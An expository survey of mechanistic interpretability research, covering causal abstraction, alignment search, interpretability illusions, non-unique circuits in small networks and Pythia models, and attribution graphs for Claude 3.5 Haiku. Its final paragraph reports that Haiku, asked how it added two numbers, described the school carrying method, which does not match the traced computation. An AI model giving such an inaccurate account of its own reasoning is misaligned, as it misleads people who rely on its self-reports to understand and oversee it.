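Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general account of when an algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of a network. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each with variables and equations. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of network variables and leaves any remaining network variables unused. It also maps each state of that set to a value of the algorithm's variable.

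An alignment gives us two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. If L is the network and H the algorithm, then H is a causal abstraction of L when

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. Ibeling and Icard's theorem about tables of potential outcomes uses a similar notion of abstraction.

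An abstraction of this kind drops some variables, merges others and merges their values. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with two neurons that compare two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both output zero if the numbers are equal; otherwise, exactly one output is positive. We can replace both neurons with a single variable, "same or different". This discards the size of the difference, which is acceptable only if the size doesn't affect the variables we keep.

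The group's state when the network runs on the input (4, 5, 9) counts as S = 9 by definition, so the researcher doesn't have to work out in advance which activations represent 9. If two inputs with different sums leave the group in the same state, the definition gives that state two values of S, and the alignment is wrong. The definition also restricts the test to states of the group that some real input produces.

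Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand that works this way. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. Replacing both intermediate results, each from its own source, gives 531,441 more. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

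Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the theory also allows for approximate abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of it, but a limited one, because it compares only final outputs.

### Learning where a variable is

In the hand-built network, each intermediate result has its own neurons. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Suppose an adding network stores S and Z in two neurons as

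n₁ = 0.6S − 0.8Z and n₂ = 0.8S + 0.6Z,

and outputs 1.4n₂ − 0.2n₁, which equals S + Z. Neither neuron holds S by itself. If the researcher patches n₂ from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 17.76, which matches no sensible hypothesis.

But 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ equals S. If she rotates the axes, she can read off S and Z separately, replace S with 9, keep Z at 3, and rotate back. The network then outputs 12. This procedure is a distributed interchange intervention. The alignment map is the function that converts activations into the new coordinates.

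Several of the same researchers had earlier developed distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the patched network's outputs as close as possible to the algorithm's. She then measures the accuracy on pairs she didn't use in the search. *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a short talk on these methods, also describes the reverse procedure, in which researchers choose where a variable should be and train the network until the variable is there.

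The search succeeded on a network trained to do hierarchical equality. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not align the algorithm with any sets of neurons, but rotating a hidden layer revealed it. This is better than a list of important neurons because it shows where the network stores each intermediate result and what happens when that result changes.

Learning the map is also risky because the search selects a map that makes the algorithm succeed, and a flexible enough map might do this even if the network doesn't use that algorithm.

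### When every algorithm fits

The definition of abstraction allows any map that we can reverse exactly, not just rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, given five assumptions, this freedom makes any algorithm for a task an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The test then can't show which of those algorithms the network uses.

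- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input. This is almost certain for a transformer with random weights if its activations are exact real numbers.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activations would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
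- The network gives the right answers.

The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose a network adds Y and Z first, but someone claims that it adds X and Y first. The activations on (1, 2, 3) differ from those on every other input, so a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute X + Y = 3, and put 3 in one coordinate and everything else in the others. We can design the reversed map so that when the researcher changes the 3 to a 9, it returns activations from which the network will output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network's output then matches the algorithm's, even though the map did the addition of X and Y.

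The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B ("Mary and John ... Mary gave it to John") or A, B, B, A. The maps were small invertible neural networks.

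Models with random weights can't do the task, yet the learned maps reached 100% accuracy at every model size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before and after that point. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover untrained networks because they don't give the right answers.

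Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their scores came close to 100% only when the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and they roughly followed the model's performance.

The choice of map can greatly change the result, as it did for a small network trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results are no longer there, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even when the network was untrained.

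No map could make one of the algorithms fit. This algorithm copies the first of the four objects and then computes the answer in a single step, and it scored only about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough, because the activations do seem to contain the first object's identity. In practice, then, some algorithms are hard to fit, but the test can still give a perfect score to a network that has learned nothing.

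### Patches that open dormant pathways

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction in a component's activations. Such a patch changes the output if the two prompts differ along that direction and later layers respond to it. They found that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated directions, a *disconnected* one, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later layers, and a *dormant* one, which would affect the output if its value changed but has the same value on both prompts.

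They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three neurons, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and its output is 2·H2 + H3. H1 is disconnected, H2 is dormant, and only H3 carries x to the output. Suppose we patch activations from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1, along the direction halfway between H1 and H2. H1 differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of this to H1 and half to H2. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had changed the number being copied, although H3 has not changed and H2 is zero on every ordinary input.

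Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a similar case in GPT-2 small. One feed-forward layer contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit, but distributed alignment search found a direction in it that seemed to encode the position of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Patching the whole layer leaves the dormant direction at its usual value, so the large effect disappears.

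The same idea helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed the search method, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that the patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information across many neurons. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores, so a good description of what the network represents may include those directions.

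Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used to detect an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores, patches along what is left, and counts the direction as illusory if most of the effect disappears. In the copying network, Wu and colleagues apply it to H3, which everyone agrees does the copying. The full patch gives 5, but the reduced one gives only 1.8, so the test wrongly counts H3 as illusory.

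If we rescale the reduced direction to length 1 before patching, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse. But the misleading direction between H1 and H2 also gives 5 after rescaling. The test therefore can't identify H3 in this network with or without rescaling, so their criticism of it still holds.

Wu and colleagues also object to the GPT-2 example. In the feed-forward layers, the interchange intervention accuracy was between 0.0% and 4.2%, though the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They would have concluded that the search had found nothing, since they see accuracies of around 85% in their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model. The objection is fair for this example, because a patch can halve the preference for "Mary" without making the model choose "John", and a researcher who insisted on high accuracy would not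 have been misled. But insisting on high accuracy doesn't help with the copying network, where the misleading patch gives the right output every time.

Both sides accept the mathematics, and much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch proves. It proves that changing those activations affects the output, but not that the network uses them to choose a name on ordinary prompts. Craver, Glennan and Povich's criteria require a component's activity under stimulation to overlap with its ordinary range. The patch to H2 fails this requirement because it sets H2 to 2, while H2 is always 0 on real inputs. So Wu and colleagues are right that the dormant pathway is a fact about the network, but Makelov and colleagues are right that the network doesn't do the task that way.

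Such patches are hard to detect from the outside. They needn't be unusually large, since a patch along one direction never moves the activations further than replacing the whole state. Comparing such a patch with a patch to the whole component is a useful check, but a component can contain two genuine contributions that partly cancel, and changing one then has more effect than changing both. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues had confirmed by other experiments had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

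### Which maps should we allow?

The most common restriction allows only linear maps. The usual argument is that if a linear map can extract some information, later parts of the network can probably extract it easily too. The Pythia results support this restriction because linear maps mostly failed on models that couldn't do the task.

But a network might store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to record each symbol and its magnitude to record the symbol's position in the sequence. When they wrote, nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, so linear maps may miss little in those models.

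Linearity also doesn't exclude every false algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can pick out spurious features, by combining a neuron that has no effect with a direction that does. An arithmetic version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrates the problem. A network computes the total T = X + Y + Z in one step and outputs it. It also computes D = X + Y, but nothing later uses D.

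A researcher who believes that the network adds X and Y first can define two new coordinates, S = D and R = T − D. This map is linear and reversible. On ordinary inputs R equals Z, and the output always equals S + R. If she sets S to 9 and keeps R at 3, T becomes 12 when she converts back to the original neurons, so the network outputs 12. Her algorithm will score 100% on every pair of inputs, even though D, the neuron that holds X + Y, has no effect on the answer.

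Another proposal is to prefer simple maps, but it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself, and Sutter and colleagues say that the field never agreed on how to prevent this. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also scores 100%, the trained network's score of 100% isn't evidence of anything it learned.

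The most promising restriction is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues learned a map from sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. Its accuracy was low, even though their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names. An ordinary held-out test had therefore not been strict enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite more encouraging results from a study that used only linear maps. The researchers located variables in a language model that helped predict whether it would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might also be able to do this for a price in Turkish lira. The variables' usefulness for prediction is hard to explain if they existed only in the map.

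Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to specify that algorithm. Their method makes many variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then checks whether activations are more alike among variants of the same network than between variants of different networks. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the method can't tell the two networks apart.

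One test used networks built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

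These results suggest that activations contain information about the algorithm that is missing from the answers. But the method measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into another's, so it still relies on linearity. For the language models, it also relies on published circuits to decide which parts it can safely change.

### Structure or behaviour?

Philosophers faced the triviality problem long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is far too easy for an object to count as running a program. David Chalmers replied that the object must have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations among them. The theorem about alignment maps revives the problem, because an unrestricted map can satisfy causal requirements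 too.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and say that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, even a very complicated one. Such a map provides control, since for every change we could make to the algorithm, some change to the network has the same effect. They think an interventionist has no reason to require more.

But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a map contrived to fit the old inputs won't do that. They therefore expect the right restrictions on maps to depend on the kind of network and on what we want to predict.

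This also affects how we should treat an imperfect score, because the algorithm with the highest accuracy need not be the best explanation. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly, but we might prefer the simpler algorithm and say that the network misrepresents this pair, especially if further training tends to correct the error.

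Their distinction is reasonable, but "implements" is a misleading word for the weaker relation. Most people who hear that a network implements an algorithm will take this as a claim about how the network works. But with an unrestricted map, every algorithm with the right inputs and outputs would pass, so we can't infer from a pass which one the network uses. The equations only re-describe the network's behaviour, even if they look like a description of its parts.

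Passing the test is stronger evidence when the researcher restricts the map before seeing the results, because the test can then fail, as it did for linear maps on untrained Pythia models. If an algorithm passes on a trained network, fails on an untrained copy, and also predicts what happens with new kinds of input, the best explanation is that the trained network has something like the algorithm's structure.

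The adding network with the unused neuron shows why this may still not be enough. Its false algorithm passes with a linear map, even on new numbers. We can reject it by deleting D and seeing that the output stays the same, but only if we treat D and T as the network's real parts. In the researcher's coordinates, deleting D sets S to 0 and R to T, so her algorithm also predicts that the output won't change. Woodward's theory gives us no reason to prefer one set of variables to the other, but a mechanist can prefer D and T because the network computes them in separate neurons and only T leads to the answer.

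A researcher who claims to have found an algorithm should therefore also trace the connections between the parts that carry its variables. If those connections match the algorithm, it describes real structure in the network, but only down to the level of its variables.

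## Many circuits for one behaviour

Competing explanations of a network can each pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and a model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They called an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria in use, and found that explanations of very small networks almost never are. In a study of larger language models, researchers also found many circuits for one behaviour, but concluded that they all reflect a single mechanism. Whether both conclusions can be right depends on what makes two circuits the same mechanism.

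### Every explanation of a tiny network

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit in it.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach by running each circuit alone, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

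Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, "at least one input is true, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps, and accepted only mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had such mappings, 159 in total.

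They call two explanations incompatible if they simplify the same behaviour in the same way but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, most of the explanations they found are incompatible.

Some of these conflicts are less serious than they seem from the numbers alone. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. In half of them, one neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", and in the other half they swap roles. Both versions fit because the readings split each neuron's activation at different thresholds, so the activation must be at one extreme when both inputs are false, at the other when both are true, and in between when only one is. A researcher who allowed three values instead of two could say that each neuron counts the true inputs, and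 this conflict would disappear.

The two algorithms in the main example are harder to reconcile, because only one of them distinguishes A alone from B alone. But the network might run both, using different neurons for each. Similarly, all 85 claims that a particular circuit computes XOR when run alone can be true together. They conflict only if someone adds that one of the circuits is *the* circuit for XOR.

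The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The true number of readings is higher, because the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, to save time. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

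By contrast, the number of explanations fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute more logic gates at once, from one up to four, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each. Adding a fifth and a sixth gate made no clear difference. Language models learn a great many tasks, so this result gives some hope that their behaviour has fewer explanations too.

To see whether the problem persists in larger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which had at most three neurons each, and found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could feed into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits if its earlier layers contain one. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks,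 so this is weak evidence about large networks.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem at any scale. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same final vector. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these vectors don't change the output, so all of these circuits count as faithful. But the argument is only about the final vector, which two sets of connections could reach by coincidence. That would be a reason to distrust faithfulness as a criterion rather than to think that the network has two mechanisms.

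### Seventy-five copying circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. The copying rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

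An automated search removed connections one by one from five models under five conditions. It ran three times for each model in each condition, with new prompts each time, and produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a lot, but most of the variation had nothing to do with the words' frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from the same band shared only 39%. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words. But a difference between two diagrams is not enough to show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

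Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the ones specific to a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81% to 97% as much as the band itself. (The gains match the whole accuracy gap between the shared connections and the full circuits, so the added connections probably include everything outside the shared set.) The connections that the search adds for rare words therefore work almost as well for common ones.

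They also tried a looser core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, this core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. The smallest model often failed at the task, so its estimate was too unstable to use. The strict core contains most of the attention heads already known to do this kind of copying. These are previous-token and induction heads, like those in the indirect-object circuit.

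Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. If the model had two separate circuits for copying, removing one should leave the other working. So the 75 circuits are probably overlapping descriptions of one system, though parts of that system could still be interchangeable.

### Which connections to test

Suppose head H sends information to two later heads, J and K, and the search keeps the connection from H to J but rejects the one from H to K. Edge-level evaluation preserves only the selected connection, so J gets H's clean output and K gets its corrupted output. Source-level evaluation preserves everything H sends, so K gets the clean output too. Most circuit studies evaluate at the source level.

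In the largest Pythia model, the strict core got about 12% of prompts right at the edge level but about 97% at the source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would think that the strict core explained copying almost completely.

Source-level evaluation also hides the fact that many different diagrams work, because it gives the same score to any two diagrams with the same heads as sources, whatever their arrows.

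How similar circuits look also depends on the size of their nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components vary little between inputs, but are also similar across unrelated tasks, because the same feed-forward blocks keep appearing. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task. Finding the same large components twice is therefore weak evidence that the model used the same mechanism twice.

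### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable difference between the bands, but this means little unless their method can detect a difference when there is one. They tested the method by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing most of the attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while removing most of the feed-forward layers impaired recall but not copying.

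The method passed this check in all six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections on average and worked on each other's prompts, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The check was easy, because copying with attention heads and looking up answers with feed-forward layers are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that the check doesn't show whether their method would detect naturally occurring competition between mechanisms.

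- They used one family of models and two tasks. The second task was verb agreement, where they ran only the main tests and again found that the circuits transferred well.
- Their test could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.
- The search makes one decision about each connection for all word positions, so two bands that use a connection at different positions look the same.
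- They did not look for differences between features inside a head or layer.

A more basic problem is that transfer can succeed even when the mechanisms differ. All 85 XOR circuits would pass a transfer test, since each gives the right answer on every input. Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the last position from one band into another, and in the four larger models the output followed the patch at least 94% of the time. But their headline result comes from layers near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. The patch would then work however the model had computed that answer. The shared core and the fact that removing any one circuit destroys the behaviour are better evidence for a single mechanism.

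Other studies suggest more diversity. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits for the indirect-object task, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. Mahale also reports that the circuits were functionally uncorrelated, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence that the circuits were not all versions of one mechanism.

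But a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, probably too few to reproduce the behaviour. Mahale also varied the type of ablation, so some of the circuits are answers to different causal questions. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied only the words. Both results could be right, because a stable mechanism may look different under different ablations.

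In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three language models. To answer one question with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. When Yavuz patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that in one model, Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer.

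Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This happened more often when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. When a model barely favours "Scar", many small interventions can change its answer. Finding several subsets that can each change an answer therefore doesn't mean that the model has several ways of producing it.

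### When are two circuits the same mechanism?

In Rubin's framework, keeping only one circuit and keeping only another are two different treatments. If both leave the network's answer unchanged, they have the same effect. Someone who uses the framework can report 85 treatments with the same outcome without asking whether they share a mechanism.

An interventionist would compare what the circuits imply about further interventions. Leaving a connection out of a circuit doesn't imply that cutting it in the intact network would have no effect, because the search tested that connection only after removing many others. A researcher therefore has to specify what each circuit implies about the intact network before comparing them. She can then carry out any intervention for which the implied results differ. If the implied results are the same for every intervention, an interventionist has no reason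 to say that the circuits describe different mechanisms.

Counterfactual theories are about particular runs. When an intact network processes a prompt, all its routes run at once, including those in different circuits. On Halpern's definition, circuits that seem to be competing explanations may therefore be parts of one joint cause, as when two attention heads are both active, or one of them may be only an inactive backup. An automated search can't distinguish these cases because it measures each connection in a network it has already altered.

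A structural approach compares two circuits by whether they carry out the same high-level causal model. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this test, the two XOR algorithms are not equivalent, even though one network can implement both. A network whose hidden neurons only count the true inputs can implement "at least one but not both", but not "A without B, or B without A", because those neurons don't record which input was true. Sun and Toneva also require a fixed level of description, because they found that their definition gives absurd results without one.

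For a mechanist, two circuits show the same mechanism if they have the same kinds of parts, doing the same things, organised in the same way. The Pythia circuits largely meet this standard. The connections between components vary, but the core contains heads that record the preceding word and heads that use this record to copy.

Mechanists also have to decide whether two behaviours are the same before asking whether they have the same mechanism. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers treat a mechanism and the behaviour it explains as interrelated, so studying behaviour is part of finding the mechanism. Pythia models settle on the answer after 61% to 72% of their layers for common words and after 78% to 90% for rare ones. A mechanist could reasonably see this as one mechanism working under easier and harder conditions, but she might change her mind if rare words also produced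 different kinds of errors.

Her answer also depends on how finely she describes the parts, as with the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. *Same behavior, different mechanism* gives another example, with 30 small networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are always right, but the smallest group of units that carries this information has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So the networks can't all have the same circuit, even though they may all run the same algorithm.

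Much of the apparent conflict between the XOR and Pythia studies comes from how they count explanations. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as different if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count circuits as the same if they work on each other's inputs. Swapping these criteria would give many explanations for Pythia and one mechanism for the XOR circuits. The XOR experiment shows that the usual tests can't single out one explanation, but not that the network has thousands of mechanisms. The Pythia experiment is good evidence that a word's frequency doesn't change how the model copies it, but weaker evidence that the model copies in only one way.

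### Does it matter if explanations are not unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If several circuits all let us predict or control a model, it may not matter which one we choose. Méloux and colleagues think this view can settle the dispute about patches that open dormant pathways, because such a patch still gives control over the output. But it doesn't settle the dispute for anyone who wants more than control from an explanation.

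How unique an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require only finding a group of dimensions related to a concept, while editing a specific piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements. They also argue that success on a test task is informative about a larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. This seems right, and it means that someone who cares only about usefulness still has to consider rival explanations whenever conditions change.

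Disagreement between analyses is especially harmful in auditing. Mahale turned each circuit into a simple statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. An auditor can't rely on such a statement if another analyst using equally defensible settings would have written the opposite.

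A second reply is that several explanations can be true together. Philosophers readily accept this when the explanations have different purposes or levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude these cases by holding both fixed, but they also point out that physics has rival formulations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which description is right.

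The comparison is only partly apt, because no experiment can decide between the two versions of mechanics, while many could distinguish rival accounts of a network, any part of which researchers can change. The tests that Méloux and colleagues used didn't distinguish the circuits, but other tests might. Even after every possible test, researchers would probably still have a choice, since several simplifications of the same network can be accurate. Those simplifications wouldn't contradict one another, and researchers could choose between them according to what they need.

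The third reply is to adopt stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because several may be equally small, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it has one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for everything it leaves out. They also recommend checking explanations against several criteria at once.

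Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend evaluating circuits at the edge level, testing them under other conditions, and running the search at least three times, keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This filtering would remove much of the noise, but it could also hide redundancy. Suppose a model uses two equally good routes and each search keeps one of them at random. A majority vote over three searches would keep the route that appeared more often and discard the other.

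Some evidence suggests that this happens in larger models. The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but only 14% in the largest, as one would expect if the search had more interchangeable routes to choose from. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results are consistent with such redundancy but don't establish it. To test for it, a researcher would have to identify two candidate routes and remove each one separately and then both together, as with a head and its possible backup.

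## Attribution graphs and explanations of a substitute model

The rival circuits for copying and XOR were at least made of the network's own parts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead trained a more readable model to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, and traced circuits in the imitation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to tasks such as adding numbers and writing rhymes. Such an explanation can fail because the circuit diagram misdescribes the imitation, because the imitation works differently from Haiku, or because Haiku works differently on other prompts.

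### Building the substitute

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced Haiku's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a large set of units called features, of which only a few are active at once. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If a_k stands for the activations of the features at layer k, and D_k→l for the matrix that determines what they write to layer l, the imitation of layer l's output is

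ŷ_l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l.

Training reduces the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the layer's true output, and penalises activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with its feed-forward layers swapped for these features. Errors at one layer feed into the next, so they can build up. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. This test was harder than one on ordinary text because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

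To explain the output on one prompt, they build a closer imitation, the local replacement model.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Run the version with features, but hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their saved values.
3. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the true feed-forward output and the imitation. This constant is an error node.

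The substitute model's output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt being studied. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder missed. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight a_s × w_s→t, where a_s is the activation of s and w_s→t is the strength of the connection. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

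### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". To learn what the active features do, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Some features respond to sums of roughly a certain size. Another responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The plots fully describe the features on these problems. Labels based only on samples of ordinary text were less reliable. The researchers had at first mistaken a "6 and 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

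In simplified form, the graph contains two parallel routes.

- *Rough size.* Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums near 92.
- *Last digit.* Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

The two routes meet at 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

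The step in the middle of each route is unavoidable. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that simply adds a contribution from each digit can't detect only sums of 5. If both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 activated it, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would too, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of sums. The model therefore needs intermediate features that work like entries in a memorised addition table. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

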